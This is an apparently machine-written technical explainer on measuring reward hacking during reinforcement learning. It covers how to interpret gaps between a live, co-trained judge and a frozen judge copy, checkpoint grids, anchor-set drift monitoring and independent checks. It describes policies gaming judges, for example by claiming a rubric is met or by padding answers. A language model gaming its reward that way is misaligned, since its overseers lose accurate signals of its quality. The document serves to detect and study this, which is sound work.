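# Interpreting a Widening Gap Between Live and Frozen Judge Scores

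## What a widening gap shows and leaves open

In a typical reinforcement learning step, a language model (the policy) writes several responses to a prompt, each response receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. In arithmetic or programming, a simple checker can often supply the score. No such checker exists for essays or medical advice, so developers use a second model, the judge, to score these responses. Some judges are reward models, networks that developers train on pairs of responses that people have ranked. Others are ordinary language models prompted with grading criteria, often a rubric, which is a checklist of points that a good response should meet.

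Developers use the judge's score as a proxy for a response's true quality, which they cannot observe at every step. True quality here means how good the response is by the standard they want the judge to apply. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how the score and true quality diverge. Early in training, a high score usually goes with high true quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the judge's training data, where surface features such as formatting or an authoritative tone can dominate the score.

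Some developers update the judge during a training run and keep an unchanged earlier copy. They use the updated version, called the live judge, to supply the training reward, and the unchanged copy, called the frozen judge, only to measure. The results become hard to interpret when the live judge's scores rise and the frozen judge's do not.

### Why developers update the judge

A judge that stays fixed while the policy changes will eventually have to score outputs that its builders did not anticipate. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a frozen judge also gives no further signal once the policy satisfies every distinction the judge can draw.

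Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to remove this ceiling by having one model both write and judge responses. They started from Llama 2 70B. For each new prompt, the model wrote four candidate responses and scored each out of five three times, and the team averaged the three scores. The candidates with the highest and lowest averages formed a preference pair. The team then trained the model on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The resulting model wrote and judged the responses in the next round.

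The judging improved along with the writing. On held-out human rankings, the judge ordered pairs of responses as people did 78.7% of the time in the first iteration, 80.4% in the second and 81.7% in the third. Those rankings covered responses from an existing dataset, so they don't establish whether the judge scored the third model's own outputs correctly. Those outputs were more than twice as long on average as the first model's, and Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur in their setup. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, published later in 2024, included a self-rewarding baseline with a limit on response length. That baseline's agreement with people did not rise steadily over four iterations, measuring 63.0%, 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5%. The levels are not comparable between the two papers, but the later results show that a live judge does not necessarily improve as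 it changes.

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) updates the judge more deliberately while training policies for writing and roleplay. Every five training steps, an automated designer checks recent outputs and their scores for reward hacking, faults that the criteria miss, and saturation, where nearly all outputs receive the same score and the judge no longer ranks them. The designer then proposes revised scoring systems and compares them with the current one on the same outputs. If none does better, the current one stays. The updates change the criteria, how they are scored and how the scores are combined, but not the judge's underlying language model, so the live judge here is the whole scoring system.

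In one control run relevant to the case for updating the judge, Li and colleagues took the final scoring system from the evolving run and used it, unchanged, from the first step of a new run. On the roleplay benchmark, the new policy scored 60.6, against 65.7 for the policy whose judge had evolved alongside it. The difference on writing was much smaller, 56.3 against 57.0. So a good final judge did not make up for the missing intermediate judges, at least in roleplay.

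Updating can also do harm, because a judge that learns from its own verdicts also learns from its own mistakes. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured this with Llama-3.1-8B as both policy and judge on safety prompts. They corrupted some of the reward labels until the labels matched the verdicts of a stronger model, gpt-5, on only 72.1% of outputs. After a first update shared by both runs, they continued training with a self-updating judge in one run and a frozen judge in the other. By the third iteration, answer quality as scored by gpt-5 had fallen a further 12.8 points with the updating judge and 0.1 points with the frozen judge. When the labels initially matched gpt-5's verdicts on only 17.0% of outputs, the further falls were 48.8 and 6.0 points. The frozen judge supplied the training reward, so the result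 concerns the effects of co-training and doesn't show how well a frozen judge works for evaluation.

Shared weights can cause a similar problem even when no labels are corrupted. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) warns that when one small set of added weights is trained both to write code and to compare programs, those weights can drift in a way that raises training reward without improving performance on unseen problems.

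### Why they keep a frozen copy

Once the judge changes, its average score is no longer a reliable record of progress. A rise from 0.60 to 0.80 may mean that the outputs improved or that the judge marked differently. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models for chemistry, describes an updating judge as a "moving target" and a frozen one as a control variable. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the judge fixed by scoring the responses from every iteration of self-rewarding training with a single outside model, GPT-4o-mini. By those scores, the difference between the preferred and the rejected responses shrank ninefold.

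When the training judge is first frozen, the frozen copy and the live judge are the same model and give the same scores. Any later disagreement between them about a given output, beyond random variation in scoring, must come from updates to the live judge.

Testing a policy on held-out prompts does not replace scoring it with a second judge. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the reward on held-out prompts rose with the training reward, which is decent evidence that the policy had not merely memorised its training prompts. But the same judge scored both sets, and the paper treats the judge's reliability as unsettled because it has no human or cross-judge comparisons.

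### The gap is a difference between two errors

Take a batch of the policy's current outputs. Let L be the live judge's mean score on the batch, F the frozen judge's mean score on the same batch, and Q the batch's mean true quality, all on one scale from 0 to 1. The gap is L − F. A judge's error is its mean score minus Q, so a positive error means that the judge is too generous. Adding and subtracting Q gives

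L − F = (L − Q) − (F − Q)

gap = live judge's error − frozen judge's error

True quality, Q, cancels out of the gap between live and frozen scores, and no improvement in measurement changes that. Scoring ten times as many outputs gives more precise estimates of L and F but still provides no information about Q.

Suppose that the live judge's score (L), the frozen judge's score (F) and true quality (Q) all start at 0.60. Some weeks later, L has risen to 0.80 and F is still 0.60. The three values of Q below fit those scores equally well.

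| True quality | Live judge's error | Frozen judge's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

In the top row, the policy has not improved and the live judge's score is wrong. In the bottom row, the whole gain is real and the frozen judge's score doesn't reflect it. True values outside this range are also consistent with the two scores. If the true value is 0.50, both scores are too high, and if it is 0.90, both are too low.

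Watching the gap over time helps a little. If each judge had a constant error, the gap would be constant, so a widening gap means that at least one error has changed. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained a policy on medical prompts with gpt-4o-mini as judge and regularly scored its answers to a separate set of medical questions with both the training judge and a stronger model, claude-sonnet-4-6. The gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

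Yang and colleagues infer reward hacking and point out that a fixed bias in either judge could not produce such a divergence. They acknowledge that the comparison alone cannot rule out a reference judge whose errors change with the policy, so they also cite as evidence the criteria that the training judge over-credited and the increasingly template-like outputs. Neither judge changed during their runs, so their result is an analogue of a live–frozen gap rather than an example of one. Changing errors in the reference judge are a bigger concern with a real frozen copy, because it is an older version of the live judge and there is no particular reason to trust it on new outputs, whereas their reference judge was a stronger model than the training judge.

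It helps to know what an error consists of. When a judge simply accepts or rejects, its mean score is its acceptance rate and Q is the share of outputs that are good. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measures the error of a training judge in just this way, as its pass rate minus the share of answers that match a hidden answer key. Some algebra splits that error into two parts:

error = (share of bad outputs × false-positive rate) − (share of good outputs × share of those that the judge rejects)

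The false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the judge accepts. In the top row of the table, a live judge that accepts every good output and half the bad ones has an error of 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. In the bottom row, a frozen judge that rejects every bad output and a quarter of the good ones has an error of −0.80 × 0.25 = −0.20. Real judges make both kinds of mistake. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* attributes part of the failure of self-rewarding training to an imbalance between over-rewarding wrong answers and under-rewarding correct ones.

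Because the two parts have opposite signs, a judge can have a mean error of zero and still be wrong about many individual outputs. The agreement measure of Zhu and colleagues avoids this by averaging 1 − |o − r| over the policy's own outputs, where o is the reference score and r is the judge's, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. But the measure doesn't show whether the judge scores too high or too low, and the gap depends on the direction of the error.

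### Three explanations

Exploitation means that the policy gains live-judge score by triggering the judge's errors, without a matching gain in true quality, so the live judge's error rises. It is hard to tell from a high live score whether this has happened. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the training judges were fixed, and all policies eventually received almost the maximum reward from them. According to the reference judge, which was itself a larger model, the policies trained with non-reasoning judges had engaged in severe reward hacking, while those trained with judges that reason before scoring had become much better. A rise in the live judge's error does not prove exploitation either, because the error also rises when the judge becomes more generous towards every output.

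In unrecognised improvement, true quality rises but the frozen judge cannot tell the better outputs from the old ones. For example, a policy may learn to fix a subtle flaw in its mathematical proofs. A frozen judge that never noticed the flaw gives the repaired proof the same score as the broken one. The frozen judge's error becomes negative, and the live judge is right to score higher.

Frozen-judge misreading is also an error by the frozen judge, but it occurs because an output looks unlike those the judge was built for, whether or not quality has changed. For example, a policy might start putting its conclusion first or writing in terse notes, and the frozen judge might mark this down as incomplete. The judge may equally over-credit a format that is new to it.

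Either of these frozen-judge faults could produce the bottom row of the table, and the mean scores cannot distinguish between them, but the remedies differ. If the frozen judge lacks skill, rewriting the new outputs in the old style won't fix that, and developers need a more capable frozen judge. If the problem is the unfamiliar form, it may be enough to put the outputs back into a familiar form or show the judge examples of the new one.

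More than one explanation can be true at once, since a policy can learn both to reason better and to pad its answers. The middle row of the table, where true quality is 0.70, is an example if the policy gained the other 0.10 of its live score by a trick. Half of the gap is then exploitation, and the other half is real progress that the frozen score doesn't reflect. In such cases, a developer needs to estimate how much each judge's error has changed rather than choose a single explanation.

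### Negative gaps and zero gaps

A live judge can also score below its frozen copy, which usually suggests that an update taught the live judge to penalise a trick. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a similar case. Its policy increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation that the prompt asked for, and the judge often gave such responses high scores. When the researchers told the judge to give no credit for bare claims and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met, the mean score for the same responses fell from 0.83. The researchers only regraded the responses and did no co-training, but if the stricter judge had been live and the original one frozen, the gap would have been negative because the trick would still have fooled the frozen judge.

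However, the sign of the gap does not show which judge is more accurate. If the live judge gives a score of 0.50 and the frozen judge 0.70, true quality may be 0.50, which would mean the update improved the live judge, or 0.70, which would mean the update made it too strict. Improving a judge on some examples does not guarantee that it improves on others. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that one judge exactly matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases its developers used for tuning, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

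A gap of zero is only weak evidence that the scores are accurate. The two judges are identical at the moment of freezing, so the gap starts at zero however accurate they are. It stays at zero as long as their errors stay equal. If both give a score of 0.80 when true quality is 0.50, both are wrong by 0.30 and the gap is still zero. This is a realistic concern because the live judge inherits the weaknesses of the model it started from, and a policy that exploits an inherited weakness raises both scores. Exploiting a weakness opens a positive gap only if the live judge's updates created that weakness or made it worse.

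### What each explanation predicts

The table below covers each explanation separately, for the case where it alone produces a positive and widening gap. The last column covers old outputs, a stored set from before the gap opened that the live judge rescores after each update. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) prescribes a similar check for a safety judge, which is to repeat the validation on all stored items after every version change and keep the old decision threshold only if it still meets the original rule. The frozen judge's scores on old outputs cannot change, apart from random variation. The live judge's scores on them should stay roughly level under all three explanations, so a general rise points to a change in how the live judge scores.

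| Explanation | Live score, current outputs | Frozen score, current outputs | True quality, current outputs | Live score, old outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Rises | Flat, or falls if quality falls | Flat or falling, or rising by less than the live score | Roughly level, except on old outputs that happen to contain the trick |
| Unrecognised improvement | Rises | Flat, or rises by less than quality does | Rises about as much as the live score | Roughly level on average, though the live judge may rank some old outputs differently |
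| Frozen-judge misreading | Follows true quality | Too low for the quality of the outputs; may fall even when quality is steady | May rise, fall or stay the same | Roughly level, because the old outputs have the familiar form |

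## Separating a changed judge from a changed policy

During co-training, the policy's outputs and the live judge change at the same time, and the training log records only their combined effect on the live score. Developers can separate the two effects afterwards if, at regular intervals, they save the policy's outputs on a fixed set of prompts and a checkpoint of the judge, including its weights, prompt, rubric and sampling settings. Each saved judge then scores each saved set of outputs, which gives a grid with one row per policy checkpoint and one column per judge checkpoint. Saving the policy's weights is also useful because developers can then sample outputs on new prompts later.

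### The two-by-two case

The smallest useful grid has two judges, one frozen and one live, and two sets of outputs, one from the step when the developers froze the judge and one from today.

| | Frozen judge | Live judge | Live minus frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old outputs | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| New outputs | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| New minus old | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Both judges score the same old outputs, so the 0.10 gap in the first row must come from the judge's updates. If those updates had raised the live judge's scores by 0.10 on everything, the gap on the new outputs would also be 0.10. It is 0.23, and the extra 0.13 appears only when the updated judge scores the new outputs.

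The same arithmetic explains the rise in the training log. The live judge gave the old outputs 0.60 when the frozen copy was made, and it now gives the new outputs 0.85. Of this 0.25 rise, 0.10 appears when only the judge changes, 0.02 appears when only the outputs change, and the remaining 0.13 appears only when both change. The 0.10 is not evidence that the policy improved, whichever judge's scores are correct.

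The policy gained 0.15 according to the live judge and 0.02 according to the frozen judge, and the remainder does not show which judge is right about the new outputs. The remainder is the change in the live judge's error from old outputs to new ones, minus the same change for the frozen judge, so true quality cancels out, as it does in the gap.

The split into 0.10 and 0.13 is also approximate, because a more generous judge may not be equally generous on all outputs. Suppose that both judges either accept or reject each output, and that the live judge accepts everything the frozen judge accepts plus a quarter of what it rejects. This adds 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 to the score on the old outputs and 0.38 × 0.25 = 0.095 on the new ones, so the remainder is 0.135 rather than 0.13. The correction is small here, but it could be large if the new outputs contained many more borderline cases than the old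 ones.

### What more checkpoints add

A larger grid can show when the disagreement arose. In the invented example below, the developer has also saved the policy and the judge halfway through the run. The corner cells are the same as in the two-by-two case.

| | Frozen judge | Halfway judge | Live judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old outputs | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Halfway outputs | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
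| New outputs | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Each row holds the outputs fixed and shows how the judge changed, while each column holds the judge fixed and shows how the outputs' scores changed. The first half of the judge's updates produced 0.09 of the 0.10 general shift. The second half produced nearly all of the remainder, since the policy's total gain is still only 0.03 under the halfway judge. A developer would therefore start with the examples that trained the judge in the second half of the run, and with whatever the policy began to do after the halfway point.

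*CogEvol* (2026), a report on models that write interactive teaching pages, includes a real example of re-scoring, although its reward changed between training runs rather than during one. The original reward relied mostly on screenshots. When training made a small model's educational games worse, the team added a program that opens each page in a browser and operates its controls. They then re-scored a larger model trained on the old reward. Under the old reward, that model's game score had fallen 9.7 points during training. Under the new one, it had fallen 36 points, to 18.8 out of 100. On the other kinds of page, the model had gained as much as one trained on the new reward.

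The two rewards thus gave estimates about 26 points apart for the effect of the same training on games. The team could resolve the difference because the new reward recorded whether a game responded to input, which a screenshot cannot show. Most live judges have no such advantage over their frozen copies. The team also never compares scores from different reward versions and re-scores every baseline when the reward changes, a rule that applies to live and frozen judges too.

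### A precedent in co-evolutionary simulation

Researchers who simulate evolution faced the same measurement problem in the 1990s. In competitive co-evolution, two populations, such as pursuers and evaders, adapt to each other, and each individual is scored against its current opponents. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of such scores over time "effectively meaningless" because the opponents keep changing. A flat line might mean that both sides are improving at the same rate or that neither is improving.

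In 1995, Cliff and Miller proposed a remedy called "current individual versus ancestral opponent", or CIAO. After a run ends, the best individual from each generation competes against the best opponent from its own generation and from every earlier one, and the results fill a grid. If progress has been steady, individuals beat their ancestral opponents, and beat the oldest ones by the widest margins. If the populations have been cycling through the same strategies, an individual beats recent opponents but loses to some older ones, which produces diagonal bands in the grid.

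In the judge grid, policy checkpoints replace individuals and saved judges replace ancestral opponents. The live training curve is the diagonal of the grid, where every score comes from a different judge. Bands would be informative here too, because a policy that scores well with the latest judge but badly with one from two updates ago may have returned to a trick that the older judge penalised and the latest one no longer does.

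Real grids are rarely that regular. Cartlidge and Bullock collected 22 published CIAO plots and found that 8 showed progress, 4 showed none, and 10 showed an irregular patchwork they call tartan. None had regular bands. In their simulations of rock-paper-scissors players, either irregular cycling or random drift could produce a tartan pattern, so they advise using the plots alongside analysis specific to the problem. For a language model, that means reading the outputs behind the cells that don't fit the pattern.

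Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress means doing better against current competitors, historical progress means also doing better against earlier ones, and global progress extends to competitors not yet met. They note that prolonged progress against competitors does not imply global progress. Similarly, rising scores from every saved judge are stronger evidence of improvement than a rising training curve, but those judges all descend from one model and may share a weakness. The analogy is imperfect because a contest between simulated players has a definite result, whereas each cell of the judge grid holds a score from one model.

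Bader-Natal and Pollack argue that grids built from the best individual of each generation record successes and overlook failures, and they propose analysing the whole generation. Developers who save only the highest-scoring response to each prompt would have the same problem, so they should save a random sample of responses.

### Artefacts to rule out first

Some gaps come from the way scores are made or logged. The first thing to check is whether the judge's scores have a fixed zero. Many reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the scores r₁ and r₂ of two responses to the same prompt into the probability that people prefer the first:

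P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. A single score therefore has no meaning on its own, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. More data does not remove this ambiguity. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated scores converge to the true reward only up to an additive constant. Two checkpoints of one reward model might therefore differ by 0.10 on the old outputs only because training shifted every score by the same amount.

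The usual remedy is to fix the zero by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores of all the compared items to sum to zero. In the grid, a developer can subtract each judge's mean score on the old outputs from all of that judge's scores. Both judges then give the old outputs 0, while the frozen judge gives the new outputs 0.02 and the live judge gives them 0.15. The 0.10 disappears, as it should if the zero was arbitrary, and the 0.13 remains. Because the model only compares responses to the same prompt, the arbitrary constant can differ between prompts, so subtracting the mean separately for each prompt is safer.

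After re-centring, the two judges' scores may still be on different scales. If the updates had stretched the live judge's scores by a factor of 7.5, a gain of 0.02 on the frozen judge would be 0.15 on the live judge, even if both agreed about which outputs are better. The live scores of the old outputs would also be 7.5 times as spread out as their frozen scores, so dividing each judge's scores by their standard deviation on the old outputs corrects for the stretch. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains software agents partly on their own comparisons of attempts at a task, standardises its fitted scores because they describe relative preferences within a task and provide no common scale of quality across tasks.

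Comparing ranks avoids both problems. For each judge, the developer counts the share of prompts on which the new output scores higher than the old one. If that share is 52% for the frozen judge and 80% for the live judge, a change in the scale's zero or unit can't explain the difference. However, ranks discard the size of each gain. If the judges report the share of rubric items met, raw means are acceptable, and a difference of 0.10 between the judges on the old outputs is a real change in marking.

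The prompts must also be the same in every cell. Suppose a judge gives an average of 0.80 on easy prompts and 0.40 on hard ones. If the share of easy prompts in the log rises from 50% to 70%, the mean rises from 0.60 to 0.68 although neither the policy nor the judge has changed. The models should also receive the prompts the developers intended to send. An early bug in the *CogEvol* evaluation software sent the models a general template in place of the user's topic, and the policy had become good at polishing templates. The apparent gain over two training runs was 11.6 points before the team fixed the bug and 4.8 after.

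Parsing errors can look like low quality. A judge's reply may lack the expected score field, or the scoring program may fail to read the output, and many logging systems then record a zero. If that happens on 10% of outputs whose mean would have been 0.70, the recorded mean is 0.63. Failures can also be much more frequent. *CogEvol* gave 120 slide requests to a base model without the paper's special training, and a strict renderer accepted none of the results. After the field names were normalised, it accepted 118. Developers should log unreadable cases separately from zeros and report their number in each cell, since a new output style can raise the failure rate for one judge only.

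Sampling noise is easiest to handle with paired data. For each prompt, the developer subtracts the frozen judge's new-minus-old difference from the live judge's. The average of these values is the remainder of 0.13. If their standard deviation is 0.5 across 400 prompts, the standard error is 0.5/√400 = 0.025, so 0.13 is clearly more than noise. With 25 prompts, the standard error would be 0.10, and the same result would be weak evidence. Scoring some outputs twice with the same judge shows how much of the variation comes from the judge's own randomness.

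Finally, the frozen judge may itself change if a team calls it through a company's API, because the company can alter or retire the model. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to evaluate the main results in *QUBRIC*, a method for training on rubric scores. After that model was retired, they ran their additional analyses with Claude Sonnet 4.6, re-scored every configuration in the affected tables, and warned readers not to compare the absolute scores with the earlier ones. On PLawBench, a test of Chinese legal reasoning, their starting model scored 53.97 with the old judge and 37.1 with the new one.

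QUBRIC's gain over the starting model on that test also changed, from 8.85 points with the old judge to 4.2 with the new one. The main results come from single runs, so part of that difference could be variation between runs, but it suggests that replacing a judge can do more than shift every score by the same amount. Storing an open-weight judge locally avoids the problem. Where that is impossible, developers should have the frozen judge re-score a fixed batch of old outputs each time they use it. If those scores move by more than the judge's normal random variation, the judge has changed, and its later scores belong in a separate column of the grid.

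### Checking the live judge against fixed human labels

Once the artefacts are gone, a difference on old outputs shows that the live judge's scoring has changed, but not whether it has improved. Human labels can settle that for the old outputs. If people rate them at 0.60 on average, the updates have made the live judge score them 0.10 too high, whereas an average of 0.70 means the updates have corrected a judge that scored too low. Developers can repeat this check throughout a run with an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with fixed human labels.

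*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) develops the idea into a method for monitoring deployed products. A judge behind an API scores the product's outputs, and when the average score falls, the team needs to know whether the product got worse or the judge got stricter. The results show how well anchors detect a changed judge, but they do not test co-training directly because no policy was being trained.

Before monitoring begins, the team sets aside the anchors and records the starting judge's mean error on them, measured against the human labels. During monitoring, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals. Li's main configuration uses 200 anchors and re-scores one for every five product outputs. The anchors and their labels stay the same even when the product changes, so only a change in the judge can shift its mean error on them.

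Deciding when a shift is large enough to act on is difficult because someone may look at the results after every re-scoring. Li uses a sequential test that works like a series of bets against the claim that the mean error is unchanged. The test adds 1 to each error and halves the result to get a number g between 0 and 1, whose starting mean is q. A notional stake starts at 1. Before each re-scoring, the test picks a bet size λ using only past results. To bet that the judge has become more generous, it then multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(g − q).

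If the judge has not changed, g equals q on average, so the bet is fair and a stake of 1 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. For a judge with five scoring criteria, Li runs ten bets side by side, one in each direction for each criterion, and raises an alarm when any stake reaches 100. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts or how often anyone looks. For example, let q be 0.50 and λ be 1, and suppose the judge becomes 0.20 more generous, which moves g to 0.60. Without noise, each re-scoring would multiply the stake by 1.1, and the alarm would come after 49 re-scorings, or about 245 product outputs.

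Li contrasts this with what he describes as the industry default, an ordinary z-test on a rolling window of recent results, repeated whenever a new result arrives. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, and these chances accumulate. In simulated streams of assistant responses where nothing changed, the rolling z-test raised a false alarm 75% of the time, compared with 3% for the betting test.

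A second sequential test checks for falling scores on the product's new outputs. A stricter judge will lower those scores too, and the product alarm may go off before the anchor alarm does. Li therefore adds a guard window, a number of outputs to wait after a product alarm before trusting it. The method reports a judge change if the anchor alarm goes off by the end of that window, or if it goes off and the product alarm never does. It reports a product change only if the product alarm goes off and the anchor alarm has not gone off by the end of the window. If both have changed, it still reports a judge change, because a product alarm based on a changed judge is unreliable.

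Each test stream contained 1,200 outputs, with any change introduced at the 300th, and Li ran each condition 60 times. One change replaced the judge with a different version that gave slightly higher scores. The method detected this change in all 60 runs on assistant responses, after a median of 498 further outputs, and in 50 of 60 runs on summaries with the same settings. It never misclassified the version change as a product change, but Li acknowledges that higher scores were unlikely to trigger the product alarm, which responds only to falling scores.

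A strict scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered scores. The product also got worse in half of the 120 runs. With a guard window of 300 outputs, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 runs and wrongly attributed it to the product in the other 10. With a window of 50, it made that error in 29 runs. On summaries, where the strict prompt lowered scores further, the method was correct in all 120 runs with the 300-output window.

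These success rates depend on having enough anchors. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 outputs, the method detected the version change in only 7% of runs, so the lack of an alarm with a small anchor set is poor evidence that the judge is stable. Mean errors can also hide changes that cancel out. After the version change, the mean correctness score for assistant responses moved by −0.008, yet 30% of the responses received a different score. Some of that may be ordinary randomness in the judge, but developers should compare scores item by item as well as on average.

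The strict prompt's effect also varied by output type and criterion. It lowered helpfulness scores for assistant responses by 0.152 and overall scores for summaries by 0.230, but raised verbosity scores for the responses by 0.025. This variation is a reason for caution about the two-by-two split, which uses the shift on old outputs to estimate the general shift on new ones.

Under co-training, developers already know that the live judge has changed, because they updated it, so they would use the method to measure the size and direction of the shift in its error. Re-scoring the whole anchor set after each update measures this directly and, with 200 anchors, takes 200 judge calls. If updates are frequent, the sequential test still protects against false alarms from repeated checks. It tests the mean error, so an update that leaves the mean unchanged should seldom trigger it.

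A live judge can stay accurate on every old anchor and fail only on new outputs. Suppose the policy starts ending its answers with a paragraph saying it has checked every step, and a judge update happens to reward such paragraphs. If no anchor contains one, the live judge's error on the anchors stays the same while its error on the policy's current outputs rises. In the grid, the two judges would agree on the old outputs, and the whole gap would be in the remainder. A real improvement that only the live judge can recognise would produce the same pattern. Developers can extend the check by having people label some current outputs, but these should form a second anchor set, because adding them to the first would make the judge's error no longer comparable with its starting error.

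## Testing for exploitation of the live judge

A live judge can come to overrate the policy's current outputs in two ways. The policy may learn to write more outputs that trigger errors the judge already makes, such as overrating confident wording. Alternatively, the judge may drift. If developers update it on the policy's recent outputs and those outputs become more alike, the updates can lead the judge to give higher scores even when the policy does nothing new.

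Exploiting errors the judge already made before the freeze raises both scores, so it doesn't open a gap between them. But except for one very small experiment, all the experiments below kept the training judge fixed and therefore concern errors of this kind.

### Judge drift in a world of 4,096 outputs

In *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, Sarr (2026) trained a policy against an updating judge in a setting where a program can list every possible output. Each output is a sequence of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 sequences, each with a fixed true quality. The policy is a small neural network that assigns a probability to every sequence, and the judge is another that scores them. Sarr first trained the judge until its scores partly agreed with true quality. In the baseline runs, the policy then learned from the judge's scores while the judge kept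 updating on the policy's outputs.

After each round, Sarr recorded four quantities:

- Policy quality is the average true quality of the outputs, weighted by how probable the policy makes each one.
- Judge alignment is the Spearman correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. It is 1 if both rank the outputs identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.
- Policy entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability, and is zero if the policy always writes the same sequence.
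- Perceived quality is the average score that the judge gives the policy's outputs.

Sarr ran the baseline from five random starting points. In most runs, true quality rose sharply in the first round and then hardly changed, while one run settled at a much worse level. Judge alignment fell fastest at the beginning. By the third round the policy was almost deterministic, but perceived quality kept rising until the end.

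That late climb is the best evidence of drift. Once the policy was producing almost the same output every time, and the quality of that output had stopped changing, further rises in the live score must have come mainly from the judge's updates. Sarr did not score the baseline outputs with a frozen copy of the judge, but its scores would probably have levelled off when the outputs did, and the gap would have kept widening. In a real run, re-scoring outputs saved midway could reveal the same pattern. Re-scoring outputs from the very start may not, because the judge's recent training data no longer resemble them.

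Sarr also varied how the judge changed. The table gives the average values at the end of training.

| Condition | True quality | Judge alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, judge updated throughout | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen judge | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Judge updated once per ten policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| Oracle grounding, judge continually corrected towards true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

Freezing the judge barely raised quality, although the frozen judge ranked outputs much better than the drifted one, so drift doesn't fully explain the early plateau. A frozen judge keeps the errors it started with, and a policy can settle on outputs the judge overrates. The oracle condition rules out the possibility that the policy had run out of better outputs to find. The oracle isn't a practical method, since it needs the true quality that the judge is supposed to estimate.

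Slower updates did much better than either extreme. Sarr attributes this to the policy having more time to explore before the judge shifted. Occasional corrections from a small set of outputs with true labels raised quality a little further, to 1.977. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of slower schedules, because Sarr tried several and reported the best. The one bad baseline run also lowers the baseline mean. Averaging the scores of several judges fixed that run and raised the mean to 1.747 without improving on the good runs, so part of the gain from slower updates may also come from preventing bad runs.

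The experiment uses no language or prompts and has only one kind of true quality. It shows that drift can inflate a live score while true quality stays the same, but it doesn't show how often or how fast this happens with language models.

### Comparing the judge's rise with an independent measure

The simplest check is to measure how much of the rise in the judge's score also appears in a measure that did not supply the reward. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SeekJudge* for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They trained separate policies on three judges, including their own, SeekJudge, and kept all three judges fixed during training. They also ran every training attempt through OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks whose scripts check whether the agent completed the task.

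The table shows how the two pass rates changed over 75 training steps, in percentage points averaged over three groups of tasks. The unconfirmed rise is the judge's rise minus the scripted checks' rise.

| Training judge | Rise by the judge | Rise by scripted checks | Unconfirmed rise | Judge minus checks, start | Judge minus checks, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
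| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

The final levels alone would be misleading because they make CUAJudge and SeekJudge look fairly similar. Both ended up more generous than the scripted checks, by 17.7 and 12.4 points respectively, but SeekJudge was already 8.2 points more generous at the start, whereas CUAJudge had been stricter.

A rise that scripted checks don't confirm may still be real, because the checks make mistakes too. Wan and colleagues compared such checks with a different model-based judge on about 1,000 stored attempts. The two disagreed on 71, and a person who did not know which verdict was which sided with the judge on 48. If the checks reject valid solutions at a steady rate, the error cancels when a developer compares changes in scores. The error matters if the policy moves towards valid solutions that the checks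 can't recognise. Some of the 25 points could be real progress that the checks missed, but only if the policy made a large shift towards such solutions under CUAJudge and hardly any under the other two judges.

Developers can make the same comparison for a live judge between any two checkpoints. A checkable answer or a careful human label is a better independent measure than the frozen copy, even if only some prompts have one.

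### False positives on known-wrong outputs

Where the right answers are available, the false-positive rate shows whether a judge's acceptance rate is rising because it accepts more wrong outputs.

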